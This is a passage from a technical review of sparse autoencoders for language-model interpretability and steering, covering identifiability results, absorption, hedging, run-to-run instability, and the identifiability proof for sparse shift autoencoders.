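Cui and colleagues also claim that, in this limit, the true dictionary is the only minimum for an autoencoder with exactly as many features as concepts, but other minima can exist. If four concepts point right, left, up and down in a plane, a dictionary turned by 45 degrees, like the one in the earlier example, also has zero loss. Favouring the true dictionary would require a sparsity penalty, which this model omits. The closed-form solution is also not quite optimal for triangles. If two of the concepts are active with strength 1, the code contains 0.5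 for each and the reconstruction has half the correct length. Longer columns in the same directions lower the average loss.

The proposed remedy starts from the difference between the loss that training minimises, the error in z, and the loss that matters, the error in c. At W = A this difference is

(c − s)ᵀ(AᵀA − I)(c − s),

where I is the identity matrix. Training cannot change A, but it can weight the reconstruction error of each entry of the activation differently. Cui and colleagues give less weight to entries where many concepts interfere, using low variance as a sign of interference. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, this raised an automatic interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points on average, with gains of 0.8 to 6.9 points across the twelve layers. The score measures how well a language model can predict from a short description when a feature will be active. It does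 not test whether the feature's direction is pure.

### Recovery when concepts rarely meet

A more optimistic result appeared in the same month, June 2025. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, also write each activation as a sum of concept directions with non-negative strengths, and they allow more concepts than dimensions. They assume that

- each input contains at most K concepts, where K stays fixed as the total number n grows,
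- a concept that is present has a substantial strength on average,
- the directions are incoherent, and
- any two concepts rarely occur together.

The last condition concerns the share of inputs containing concept i that also contain concept j. The largest such share over all pairs must be far below 1/√n.

Any dictionary that fits the activations and meets these conditions contains the true directions, up to order and length, except that it may split a direction into several whose weighted sum restores it. If it has the same number of columns as the true dictionary, it cannot split any direction, which gives permutation-and-scaling identifiability. The signs are also fixed, because the strengths cannot be negative.

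The limit on co-occurrence is strict. With 10,000 concepts, 1/√n is 1%. A common concept violates the condition even if it is unrelated to all others. For example, if a tenth of all texts are in French, about a tenth of the texts that mention footprints are in French too. People might well want to steer language and gender, but both are probably too common. The limit also seems to matter in practice. In a simulation with 256 concepts in 48 dimensions, where 1/√n is about 6%, the share of recovered concepts fell sharply as co-occurrence approached this value.

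Identifiability means that the data are enough to determine the true concepts, but training still has to find them. Chen and colleagues propose an algorithm called bias adaptation, which trains the weights by ordinary gradient descent on the reconstruction error and uses a separate rule to set each feature's bias, the offset added before ReLU. The rule lowers the bias if the feature is active on more than a target share of inputs and raises it if the feature is almost never active. The full version divides the features into groups with different targets, by default ten groups from 10% down to 0.1%, so that both common and rare concepts can have a matching group.

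The recovery proof covers a simpler version with one group and a fixed bias. It assumes random Gaussian concept directions and makes the features' outputs so small that each feature learns independently of the others. The concepts must occur about equally often and be strong enough when present, and the target share must be somewhat higher than their frequency. If there are also enough features, then with high probability every concept has at least one feature whose direction comes arbitrarily close to the concept's true direction within a fixed number of steps.

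The number of features needed for the guarantee can be very large. If each input contains three equally strong concepts and the target is 1%, the bound gives about a million features per concept. In simulations where the features could influence one another, three or fewer per concept were enough, because once a feature has learned a concept, that concept no longer contributes to the error the other features learn from. The guarantee also doesn't constrain the remaining features, which may be duplicates or mixtures, and it provides no way to tell which features are correct.

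The two theories are compatible because they cover different situations and define recovery differently. Cui and colleagues study whether an autoencoder recovers the correct codes, while Chen and colleagues study whether it recovers the correct directions. Cui and colleagues' theory includes opposite pairs and triangles of features, with cosines of −1 and −0.5, which Chen and colleagues exclude by assuming incoherence. Chen and colleagues also control how often each feature is active, whereas Cui and colleagues rely on reconstruction error alone. Both theories predict recovery when concepts are rare and seldom occur together, but neither proves it for the common and correlated concepts found in ordinary text. The later proof for sparse shifts instead places its conditions on the differences between paired texts.

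### What a one-pass encoder cannot compute

Even if training has found the true dictionary, the encoder still has to compute the right code for each activation using only one matrix multiplication followed by ReLU. Classical sparse coding instead solves a new optimisation problem for every input, adjusting the code step by step to minimise the error and the penalty. The encoder is "amortised" because one learned function replaces these separate searches. The amortisation gap is the difference between the best code the encoder can produce and the best code that exists.

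O'Neill and colleagues prove that this gap cannot be zero when two or more concepts may be active and there are more concepts than dimensions, even if compressed sensing guarantees that the true code can be found. In the triangle, with at most two concepts active, the first concept should be active whenever the activation lies within 120 degrees of a₁, which is two thirds of the plane. But a ReLU feature is active only on one side of a straight line, so no choice of weights and offset gives it this region. In the triangle example of Cui and colleagues, the code (0.4, 0.2, 0) reconstructs the activation perfectly, but the encoder returns (0.3, 0, 0).

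The theorem covers every possible combination of up to K concepts, so it does not rule out good codes for particular kinds of data, such as inputs that almost always contain a single concept. It also does not contradict Chen and colleagues, whose guarantee is about directions. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that a more flexible encoder closes the gap only if it is both expressive enough and trained well enough.

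The gap can harm steering by addition, even though such steering uses only the decoder, because the encoder and decoder learn together and bad codes can lead to a bad dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 16 concepts in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They scored each method by the mean correlation coefficient, which is the average absolute correlation between learned and true dimensions under the best one-to-one matching. When the methods had to learn both the codes and the dictionary, sparse coding scored more than 10% higher than the ordinary autoencoder on the codes. On the dictionary, sparse coding and an autoencoder with an extra hidden layer in its encoder both scored about 10% higher than the ordinary autoencoder. So in this small test, the ordinary encoder also made the steering directions worse.

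The evidence from real activations is mixed. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 features on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small and had a language model describe 500 features from each. They tested how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median score was 0.83 for the encoder with the extra hidden layer and about 0.6 for both the ordinary autoencoder and an iterative form of sparse coding. The iterative method should have had the smallest gap, and they attribute its low score to poor tuning. The larger encoder also left 22% of its features permanently inactive, against 11% for the ordinary one.

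### Absorption and hedging

Real concepts often form hierarchies, in which the specific concept never occurs without the general one. For example, 100% of texts about Detroit are also about a city in the United States, which is far above any limit of 1/√n. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) distinguishes two ways autoencoders mix concepts in such cases.

The sparsity penalty causes absorption. Let p and q be perpendicular unit vectors, where p is the direction for US cities and q is the direction for whatever is specific to Detroit, and suppose both are present with strength 1 on Detroit. As with the two equally strong concepts in the rotated-dictionary example, the penalty is lower if a single feature represents both. The Detroit feature can do this with the decoder direction (p + q)/√2. The general US-cities feature then stays inactive on Detroit but still activates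 on other US cities.

In steering, adding the specific feature's decoder column raises the general concept by the same amount as the specific one. The general feature's column still represents only the general concept, but the feature does not always activate when that concept is present, so an experimenter who selects features by when they are active may overlook it.

Hedging has a different cause, reconstruction error, and occurs when the dictionary has too few columns. Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a single feature on two perpendicular concepts. The general concept was present in 25% of inputs, and the specific one in a fifth of those. The feature learned the general concept mixed with the specific one, which was about a quarter as strong. A short calculation without offsets gives the same result. A column aligned with the general concept alone leaves an average squared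 error of 0.05, and tilting it 13 degrees towards the specific concept lowers the error to 0.038.

In this toy example, a stronger sparsity penalty did not help, because the specific concept never occurs alone, so including it does not make the feature active more often. When the concepts were merely more likely to occur together, a strong enough penalty removed the mixing. When they were less likely to occur together, the feature included a negative amount of the second concept, and the penalty again had no effect. With a column for each concept, the autoencoder learned both concepts correctly when they were merely correlated.

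Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in real dictionaries by adding 64 new features to a trained autoencoder and continuing the training. If the old features had been hedging, their decoder columns should lose the parts that the new features now represent. To rule out other changes, they also continued training the original autoencoder on the same data and subtracted the change expected along random directions. They examined only the decoder because absorption changes the general feature's encoder but not its decoder.

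In tests of dictionaries with 128 to 65,536 features in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much stronger at 4,096 features and below, but even the largest dictionaries showed some. In one case, a single added feature came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that changed most in the opposite direction represented "rel", an attribute used in such links and in others.

A wider dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption. The Matryoshka autoencoder, designed to prevent absorption, uses nested sets of features of increasing size and requires each set to reconstruct the activation on its own. The smallest sets behave like narrow dictionaries, so they hedge more. Chanin and colleagues gave the smaller sets less weight in the loss, which improved several benchmark scores in Gemma. They do not expect this to eliminate both hedging and absorption, since different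 features may need different weights.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts, so researchers test real dictionaries by checking whether separate training runs agree.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on activations from Pythia-160M. The two runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed for the initial weights. They then matched the features one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42% of features were shared. With 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

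A cosine of 0.7 is also a lenient threshold for steering. It is an angle of about 45 degrees, so a column that mixes language and gender equally would count as a match for a pure language column. For most features, however, the exact threshold matters less, because the similarities formed two distinct groups, one high and one low.

The amount of disagreement depends on the method. Autoencoders trained with the ordinary penalty on the size of the code agreed with each other more than TopK autoencoders did. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90% agreement. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Chen and colleagues found that their group bias adaptation gave more consistent features than TopK on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the ordinary penalty gave more consistent features than either in three of four comparisons.

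A feature that appears in only one run may still be a true concept, because if the model has more concepts than the dictionary has columns, two runs may each learn a different selection of them. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more autoencoders and found that about 35% of features still appeared in only one of the nine. Many of these features had good descriptions, so a clear description does not show that another run would find the same feature. For example, one feature for definite articles in legal language scored 0.91 out of 1 on a test of its description, but its closest match in another run, with a cosine similarity of 0.27, responded to punctuation and short connecting words.

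*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. The low overlap between runs is therefore less worrying for steering, since features with little effect are poor candidates anyway.

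But groups of the unstable features covered the same low-dimensional subspaces in different runs, with different individual directions inside each subspace, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in which the true features were known. Within such a subspace the autoencoder achieves something like linear identifiability, so individual columns can still be mixtures of concepts. This can happen even when the autoencoder performs well overall. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

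Agreement between runs is necessary for recovering the true concepts, but not sufficient. Hedging can lead runs to the same mixture of two concepts, even when the concepts do not always occur together. In the toy model with one feature and two concepts, the tilted direction has the lowest error, so every successful training run converges on it, whatever its seed. More data would make the estimate of the tilted direction more precise, but would not bring it closer to the true direction.

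## Sparse shift autoencoders: learning from pairs that differ in several concepts

An ordinary sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct everything in an activation, including many concepts that nobody wants to steer. The sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) of Joshi and colleagues instead learns from the difference between the activations of two texts. Contrastive steering also uses such differences, but it averages them into one vector, so the texts in each pair must differ in the intended concept and little else. *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*, which they presented at a workshop in July 2025, gives the cost of collecting such pairs as a reason for the method. The SSAE splits the differences into several vectors, so it can learn from pairs that differ in several concepts.

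### What remains after subtraction

Take the two round picture frames again, the first pretty, pink and matte, the second ugly, grey and metallic. Let the five concepts be attractiveness, colour, finish, shape and object, and write 1 for each property of the first frame and 0 for its opposite. The concept vectors are then

c = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and c̃ = (0, 0, 0, 1, 1).

If activations are a linear function of the concepts, the first text has the activation a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ + a₅ and the second has a₄ + a₅. Subtracting the first from the second leaves −a₁ − a₂ − a₃. The directions for "round" and "frame" cancel, as does everything else the two texts share, such as being in English.

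The general model of the data has the same structure. For each pair, chance selects a set S of concepts that may differ, and then two concept vectors c and c̃ that agree on every concept outside S. The experimenter sees only the two resulting texts. V is the set of all concepts that differ in at least some pairs. With δz = z̃ − z for the difference between the activations and δc = c̃ − c for the concept shift,

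δz = A δc = A_V δc_V,

where A_V contains only the columns of A that belong to V, and δc_V only the corresponding entries of δc. Concepts outside V can still vary from one pair to the next. One pair may describe two round frames and another two square mugs, and as long as no pair mixes shapes or objects, neither concept is in V.

Subtraction therefore reduces the number of unknowns. Even if superposition gives A more columns than rows, A_V may have few enough columns for them to be linearly independent, and then δz and A_V together determine δc_V exactly. Linear independence requires that V contain no more concepts than an activation has entries, which Joshi and colleagues put at around a thousand for language models.

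A single difference such as −a₁ − a₂ − a₃ does not show what the three directions are. But if other pairs change only the colour, or the colour and the finish, a few fixed directions can explain the pattern in the differences.

### The autoencoder and its constraint

With the symbols used earlier for the ordinary autoencoder, the encoder and decoder are

s = E(δz − b) + d,

δ̂z = Ws + b.

Both are affine, meaning a matrix multiplication plus an offset. The code s is an estimate of the concept shift, up to the order and scale of its entries, and δ̂z is the reconstructed difference. Training looks for the weights that minimise

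‖δz − δ̂z‖²

averaged over the pairs, subject to the condition that the average of ‖s‖₀ is at most β. Here ‖s‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries in the code, so β is a budget for how many concepts may change in an average pair. An individual pair may exceed it if others stay below. In the theory, β equals the true average number of concepts that differ. If a third of the pairs change one concept, a third two and a third three, it is 2.

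Without the budget, the SSAE would be a linear autoencoder and, like principal component analysis, would achieve linear identifiability at best. Joshi and colleagues prove that, under several conditions on the pairs, the budget strengthens this to identifiability up to permutation and scaling.

The most visible change from the ordinary design is that an SSAE has no ReLU, so its activations can be negative. A ReLU suits concepts that are either present in a text or absent, but a shift can go in either direction. One of the training sets pairs "Taureau" (French for "bull") with "Cow", and "Widow" with "Veuf" (French for "widower"). The first pair goes from French to English and from male to female, and the second reverses both changes. An SSAE can represent both pairs with the same two columns by using opposite signs, whereas a ReLU autoencoder would need four columns.

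A linear encoder is also sufficient here. If the columns of A_V are linearly independent, the pseudo-inverse of A_V turns every difference into the correct concept shift. O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-pass encoder cannot compute the best codes, but their proof applies when concepts outnumber dimensions.

### Training with a budget

Gradient descent cannot minimise a count, because the count does not change when an entry shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4. An affine encoder also has no threshold to set small entries to zero, so with real, noisy activations almost every entry would count as active. Joshi and colleagues therefore limit the average of ‖s‖₁, the same sum as in the ordinary penalty.

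This sum depends on scale, so they fix every decoder column at length 1, which closes the same loophole as in the ordinary autoencoder. They also use layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales the entries of each vector to a standard mean and spread. They describe appropriate normalisation as crucial for the ℓ1 budget to work.

To enforce the budget, they add a multiplier μ ≥ 0 and form the Lagrangian

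‖δz − δ̂z‖² + μ(‖s‖₁ − β),

averaged over the pairs. Training adjusts the weights to lower this expression and adjusts μ to raise it. While the codes are over budget, μ grows and makes large codes more expensive. Once they are under budget, μ falls again. The result is like the ordinary penalty γ‖s‖₁ with a weight that adjusts itself during training.

The solution is a saddle point (a minimum in the weights and a maximum in μ), and simple alternating updates can circle such a point without reaching it. The training algorithm, ExtraAdam, dampens this circling by taking a trial step, computing the gradient there, and then applying that gradient from the original position.

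Joshi and colleagues prefer a constraint to a penalty because β specifies the desired sparsity directly, while the sparsity that results from a given γ is hard to predict. This argument is good for a count of concepts but weaker for the sum that replaces it. Three concepts that each shift the activation by a length of 4 give the same sum as one concept that shifts it by 12, so knowing that about two concepts differ per pair is not enough to choose β. Joshi and colleagues also point out that the ℓ1 penalty cannot be differentiated at zero, but their constraint contains the same norm and so has the same problem.

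### Choosing settings without labels

β therefore has to be tuned, as does the learning rate, and these are the two settings that matter most. With labelled concepts, one could try several values and keep those whose features match the labels best. The SSAE is meant for data without labels, so Joshi and colleagues use agreement between training runs. For each combination of settings, they train several models from different random seeds and compute the UDR score, which is high if the models learn the same features up to order and scale. They consider only settings with low reconstruction error, since a model that fits the differences badly may still be consistent.

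This score can detect the failure that worries them most, in which the budget is too large to have any effect and each run ends with a different arbitrary mixture of the concept directions. It would miss a mixture that every run learned, because the runs would agree. On the two datasets for which they plot the scores, UDR usually rose and fell with the mean correlation coefficient, which is reassuring to the extent that the coefficient compares the features with known concepts. Where the true concepts are not available, they compute the coefficient by comparing seeds, as UDR does, so the two measures are nearly the same.

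### From a decoder column to a steering vector

After training, steering needs only the decoder. Setting entry k of the code to 1 and all others to 0 selects column wₖ, and the steered activation is

z + αwₖ.

The autoencoder learned from differences, but under the linear representation hypothesis the experimenter can add the column to the activation of any single text.

Researchers must then name the column by trying it on some prompts. In the test with biographies, gender labels had already identified a column, which Joshi and colleagues added to the last token's activation in the final layer of Gemma-2-2B. One prompt read "The physicist worked late in the laboratory to". Without steering, all three continuations referred to the physicist as "he" or "his". At strength 2, all three used female pronouns, but they began with "her most recent project", "her latest scientific breakthrough" and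 "herself", none of which fits grammatically after "to".

Such a trial shows that the column is related to gender, but not exactly how to label it. The column might change the gender of the person described, or it might only make female pronouns more likely as the next word. These effects are hard to tell apart at the final layer, because the model converts that layer's activations directly into word probabilities. A prompt that ends where no pronoun can follow would distinguish them better.

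### Where practice departs from the theorem

The proof covers an affine autoencoder with exactly as many features as varying concepts and a limit on the number of active features. The trained SSAE differs from this model in several ways, and each difference affects which dictionary it tends to learn.

The ℓ1 budget can favour the wrong directions. One of the training sets contains equal numbers of pairs that change only gender, only language, and both. Suppose the two concept directions are perpendicular and every shift has strength 1. The true dictionary then has an average code size of (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33, slightly below the 1.41 that a dictionary rotated by 45 degrees has for every pair. If more than about 41% of the pairs changed both concepts, the rotated dictionary would have the smaller average code size. Every run might then learn the rotated dictionary, and the UDR score would be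 high even though the directions were wrong.

The count is more robust. If the strengths in the mixed pairs are even slightly unequal, the rotated dictionary has two active entries for every pair, while the true dictionary has fewer on average as long as some pairs change only one concept. Replacing the count with the sum therefore makes the guarantee depend on how often concepts change together and by how much.

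Layer normalisation is a smaller departure from the proof's setting. It rescales each vector by its own spread, so the scale factor varies from pair to pair and the computation is no longer affine. It may help training, but the proof does not cover it.

The offset b can also keep the columns of W from learning the concept shift, a problem the proof avoids by treating both maps as purely linear. In the simplest dataset, every pair goes from an English word to its French translation. If the shift were the same for every pair, the decoder could store it in b and reconstruct every difference with a code of zero. Then b would be a perfect steering vector, but the columns of W would be arbitrary. With real activations the shift varies somewhat, and the columns may capture the variation around the average instead of the average itself. Including each pair in both orders would make the average difference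 zero, so b would have no constant shift to store.

Finally, the trained models have more features than the theorem allows. The number of varying concepts is usually unknown in real text, so in their language model experiments Joshi and colleagues give the code as many dimensions as the activation. When they tested adding extra features, the features matched the true concepts less well, but steering became more accurate.

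The extra features are riskier when there are few pairs. The artificial word datasets contain only about 100 to 200 pairs each, fewer than the number of features. Real differences also contain some variation besides the intended concepts, so they will usually be linearly independent. An affine autoencoder can then give each pair its own column, pointing along that pair's difference, and encode the pair with a single active entry. This reconstructs the differences perfectly with the smallest possible ℓ1 norm, because when columns have length 1, a code's ℓ1 norm can't be less than the length of the vector it reconstructs. If a pair changes both gender and language, its column mixes the two.

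The existence of this solution doesn't prove that the trained models memorised their data, because gradient descent may well not reach it. Tests on new pairs can reveal memorisation, but neither the reconstruction error nor the budget on the training pairs would rule it out. The theorem avoids the problem by assuming unlimited data and a code of the right length.

### Which texts to pair

The choice of pairs determines V and therefore which concepts the SSAE can find. Joshi and colleagues suggest using social media posts and their replies, which are easy to collect and usually share a topic. They also argue that one could draw any two texts at random from an existing dataset. Their experiments use purpose-built word pairs and benchmarks that already come with contrasting pairs, so they do not test random pairing.

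Random pairing causes no problems if the dataset is narrow. In a collection of short phrases about coloured objects, any two phrases differ in colour, shape or object and in little else. In a broad collection of texts, almost every concept that appears in only some of the texts will differ in some pair, so V contains nearly all concepts and A_V is almost as wide as A. With the figures used earlier for GPT-2 Small, 16,896 concepts and 768 entries per activation, the columns of A_V could not be linearly independent. Subtraction would remove very few concepts, and there would still be more concepts than dimensions.

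The shifts would also be less sparse than the texts themselves if most concepts are rare. If a concept is present in a share p of all texts, two randomly chosen texts differ in it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is smaller than p only if p is above one half. Subtraction therefore removes much of what is common, such as English in a mostly English collection, but a rare concept appears in the differences nearly twice as often as in the texts, since either text may contain it. If an average text has 36 active concepts out of 16,896, all about equally rare, two random texts differ in about 72. Concepts that come in degrees, such as formality, differ at least slightly in almost every pair.

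V can be too large even in a carefully designed dataset. Joshi and colleagues build their hardest set by combining ten shapes, ten colours and ten objects into phrases such as "spherical green mug", then pairing phrases that differ in one, two or all three respects. They count every contrast between two values of an attribute as a separate concept, which gives 45 for each attribute and 135 in total. But these contrasts depend on one another. For example, the shift from green to grey equals the shift from green to pink plus the shift from pink to grey. Ten colours therefore need at most nine independent directions, and the whole set needs at most 27. A matrix with a column for each of the 135 contrasts cannot meet the linear independence condition, however many entries the activation has.

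Closely matched pairs keep V small but can leave out the concept of interest. If people nearly always reply in the language of the original post, pairs of posts and replies will contain almost no language shifts, so the SSAE cannot learn a direction for language from them. An experimenter who wants to steer language needs some pairs in which it changes, such as posts with translated replies. Collecting these pairs takes far less work than writing pairs that differ only in language, but it requires deciding in advance which concepts should vary.

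## The identifiability proof and what each assumption does

Joshi and colleagues prove that without the sparsity budget, the columns of a sparse shift autoencoder's decoder may be arbitrary mixtures of the concept directions (Proposition 1). Adding the budget makes each column a multiple of a single concept direction (Proposition 2). Both results require unlimited data, a code with exactly one entry per varying concept, and training that reaches a best solution. The remaining assumptions concern the language model and the pairs of texts.

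### The four assumptions

1. Linearity: activations are a linear function of the concepts, z = Ac.
2. Injectivity: the columns of A_V, which are the directions of the varying concepts, are linearly independent.
3. Spanning: the concept shifts δc_V that occur in the data include |V| linearly independent ones, where |V| is the number of varying concepts.
4. Diversity: for every varying concept k, the sets S that leave out k together contain all the other varying concepts,

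⋃ {S : k ∉ S} = V \ {k},

and for each S, the sizes of the changes have a joint probability density.

Injectivity ensures that two different concept shifts never change the activation in the same way. It requires the activation to have at least as many entries as there are varying concepts.

The diversity assumption has two conditions. The support condition means that for any two varying concepts, each one changes without the other in some pairs. The density condition rules out changes whose sizes take only a few fixed values or always keep the same ratio, because an exact linear relation between continuously varying sizes has probability zero.

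Diversity already implies spanning. If the sizes of the changes in S have a density, they span all |S| dimensions, and the sets S together make up V. Spanning is still worth stating separately because Proposition 1 needs only the first three assumptions.

### Without the budget, the columns can be mixtures

The proof of Proposition 1 starts from a solution that works perfectly. If the decoder W equals A_V and the encoder E is the pseudo-inverse of A_V, the encoder turns every difference A_V δc_V back into δc_V, and the decoder reproduces the difference exactly. The lowest possible error is therefore zero, and every best solution must reach it. For any such solution,

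W E A_V δc_V = A_V δc_V

for every shift in the data. The shifts include |V| linearly independent ones, and two linear maps that agree on these agree everywhere, so W E A_V = A_V. The matrix E A_V is square. If it sent some non-zero shift to zero, A_V would do so too, which injectivity rules out. It is therefore invertible, and calling its inverse L gives

W = A_V L and s = L⁻¹ δc_V.

This is linear identifiability. Joshi and colleagues point out that the loss fixes the encoder's behaviour only for differences that the varying concepts can produce. However, steering uses only the decoder.

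Every invertible L gives zero error, including the 45-degree rotation of language and gender, so a steering vector may still mix concepts. Joshi and colleagues say one possible advantage of this weaker result is that finding L⁻¹ from labelled pairs may take fewer examples than learning a nonlinear steering function. But under the linear model, subtracting the two members of a pair that differs only in concept k already gives that concept's direction. Linear identifiability adds only that this direction lies in a space of |V| dimensions, which can help remove noise.

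### Why mixing raises the count

For Proposition 2, β equals the true average number of concepts that change per pair. The true dictionary then satisfies the budget and has zero error, so every best solution has zero error as well. By Proposition 1, its code is Mδc_V, where M = L⁻¹. The budget requires that

average of ‖Mδc_V‖₀ ≤ average of ‖δc_V‖₀.

It remains to show that an invertible matrix M can meet this requirement only if it merely reorders and rescales the concepts.

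Each entry of the code is a weighted sum of concept changes, with weights from one row of M. If a pair changes none of the concepts with non-zero weight in that row, the entry is zero. If it changes at least one of them, the entry is zero only if the terms cancel exactly, which has probability 0 under the density condition. An entry that mixes several concepts is therefore active whenever any of them changes.

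Because M is invertible, its determinant is non-zero, so we can assign each concept its own row in which it has a non-zero weight. The row assigned to concept j is active whenever j changes. The average number of active rows therefore can't be lower than the average number of concepts that change, and it meets the budget only if every row is active exactly when its concept changes.

Suppose the row for concept j also contains another concept, k. The support condition guarantees that some pairs change k without changing j. These pairs would make the row active when it should be zero, and the average would exceed the budget. So every row contains one concept, and each decoder column is a multiple of one true direction.

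This argument comes from *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022), which studied a model that learns one shared representation for many prediction tasks, each of which depends on only a few underlying factors. A task's weights correspond to the concept shift, because most of them are zero and different tasks have different non-zero weights. If the learned predictors must be as sparse as the true ones, the shared representation has to separate the factors. Joshi and colleagues restate this step as a lemma and apply it to differences between activations. *A Sparsity Principle for Partially Observable Causal Representation Learning* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) had already applied it to unpaired observations, each of which carries information about only some of the underlying variables.

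The lemma does not require the concepts to be statistically independent. In experiments with images of simple three-dimensional shapes, Lachapelle and colleagues found that their sparse method separated the factors even when they were strongly correlated. A comparison method based on independent component analysis, which assumes independent factors, did much worse when the correlations were strong.

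### Why the sizes must vary

An example with two concepts shows why the density condition matters. The example and its sums are an independent calculation from the definitions of Joshi and colleagues. Suppose a third of the pairs change only concept 1, a third change only concept 2, and a third change both. Let x and y be the sizes of the changes, and compare the true dictionary with a mixed one whose columns are a₁ and a₁ + a₂:

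| Difference between activations | Code in the true dictionary | Code in the mixed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| x a₁ | (x, 0) | (x, 0) |
| y a₂ | (0, y) | (−y, y) |
| x a₁ + y a₂ | (x, y) | (x − y, y) |

If the sizes vary continuously, x − y is almost never zero. The true dictionary has (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 4/3 active entries on average, and the mixed dictionary has (1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 5/3. A budget of 4/3 therefore excludes the mixed dictionary.

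If every change has size 1, the code for the third kind of pair becomes (0, 1) in the mixed dictionary. The mixed dictionary's average falls to (1 + 2 + 1)/3 = 4/3, the same as for the true dictionary. Both dictionaries now satisfy the budget with zero error, so the guarantee fails. Steering with the column a₁ + a₂ changes both concepts.

Fixed sizes can arise with ordinary concepts. If language is either English or French and gender either male or female, with each coded as 0 or 1, every change has size 1 or −1. Real activation differences vary from pair to pair, but this helps only to the extent that they vary along the concept directions. Variation in other directions is either noise or another concept.

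Varying the direction of the changes can also help. Suppose all the pairs that change both concepts go from French to English, but half go from male to female and half from female to male. Then x − y is zero in only half of these pairs, and the mixed dictionary has an average of 3/2 active entries. No other mixture has fewer, so the true dictionary has the fewest active entries on average, even though all sizes are fixed. Reversing whole pairs would not help, because it changes the sign of x and y together and their difference remains zero.

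The assumptions are therefore sufficient but not necessary. Lachapelle and colleagues give a weaker version of the density condition, which requires only that every weighted sum of the changes in S is nonzero with probability 1, unless all the weights are zero. Sizes spread evenly over the surface of a sphere centred at zero satisfy this version, although they have no density in the surrounding space. The example with independent signs violates even the weaker version, yet the true dictionary still has the lowest count.

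### Angles matter again under the ℓ1 constraint

The ℓ1 constraint used in training favors the dictionary with the smaller sum of absolute values. Continuing the same calculation shows that this sum depends on the angle between the concept directions.

Let a₁ and a₂ have length 1, and fix every change at size 1. In the true dictionary, the sums for the three kinds of pair are 1, 1 and 2, for a total of 4. Let n be the length of a₁ + a₂. Scaled to length 1, the columns of the mixed dictionary are a₁ and (a₁ + a₂)/n. The sums are now 1 for a₁, 1 + n for a₂ and n for a₁ + a₂, for a total of

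2 + 2n.

The mixed dictionary has the smaller total if n is less than 1, which happens when the cosine between a₁ and a₂ is below −0.5. For two perpendicular directions, n is 1.41, so the true dictionary has the smaller total, 4 compared with 4.83.

But partial mixtures can win at any negative cosine. Keep a₂ and replace a₁ by a₁ + εa₂, scaled to length 1, where ε is between 0 and 1. The same calculation gives a total of

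2 + 2‖a₁ + εa₂‖.

If the two directions have even a slightly negative cosine, a small ε makes this length less than 1. At a cosine of −0.2, the best ε is 0.2, and the total is 3.96. Both the improvement and the impurity are tiny here, but they grow with the angle. At a cosine of −0.5, the best ε is 0.5, the total is 3.73, and the resulting column moves concept 2 half as far as concept 1.

These totals again depend on how the pairs combine the changes. If the two concepts move in the same direction as often as in opposite directions, small tilts of this kind increase the total unless the cosine is below −0.5 or above 0.5.

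Joshi and colleagues present as an advantage that they don't need incoherence or restricted isometry, the classical conditions that keep concept directions far apart. Proposition 2 requires only linear independence. French and Spanish directions with a cosine of 0.95 would be acceptable in theory, since the sparsity count depends only on which entries are zero. The ℓ1 constraint used in training also depends on lengths, so nearly parallel or opposed directions can still cause problems there.

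### Which concepts the pairs can separate

Two concepts that always change together cannot be separated. Every set S contains both or neither, so no pair shows that a row mixes them. Any two independent mixtures of a₁ and a₂ have the same average count as the true directions. If the sizes of the two changes vary separately, the data still determine the plane that contains both directions. If the sizes keep a fixed ratio, the spanning assumption also fails, and the data determine only one direction in that plane.

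The dependence can also be one-sided, as when formality changes only in pairs that also change language, but language sometimes changes alone. The budget then gives a pure column for language, but the column for formality may contain any amount of language. Adding that column to make a text more formal might also translate the text. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that without the support condition, some groups of factors would remain mixed while others separated. The proof supports this for concept shifts, because the row assigned to concept j can contain only concepts that never change without j.

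The support condition allows many concepts to change in each pair. Joshi and colleagues note that |V| − 1 of the varying concepts may change in every pair, provided that each concept is the unchanged one in some of them. The condition also doesn't require many different sets of changing concepts. Six sets are enough for twenty concepts if each concept belongs to a different group of three sets, because for any two concepts, at least one set then contains one and omits the other. Each set has ten concepts, so half of the twenty change in every pair. Lachapelle and colleagues give a probabilistic argument that the condition holds in most cases when there are very many different sets.

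The budget for the average number of active entries leaves little room for error when each pair changes most of the concepts. Suppose 100 concepts vary, each pair changes 99 of them, and each concept is left unchanged equally often. The true code averages 99 active entries. If one entry instead mixes two concepts, that entry is always active and the average rises to 99.01. A budget of 99.01 or more would permit the mixture, and a budget below 99 would exclude the true code. The true average is usually unknown. Pairs that change fewer concepts leave more room for error relative to the size of the budget.

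### Other kinds of supervision

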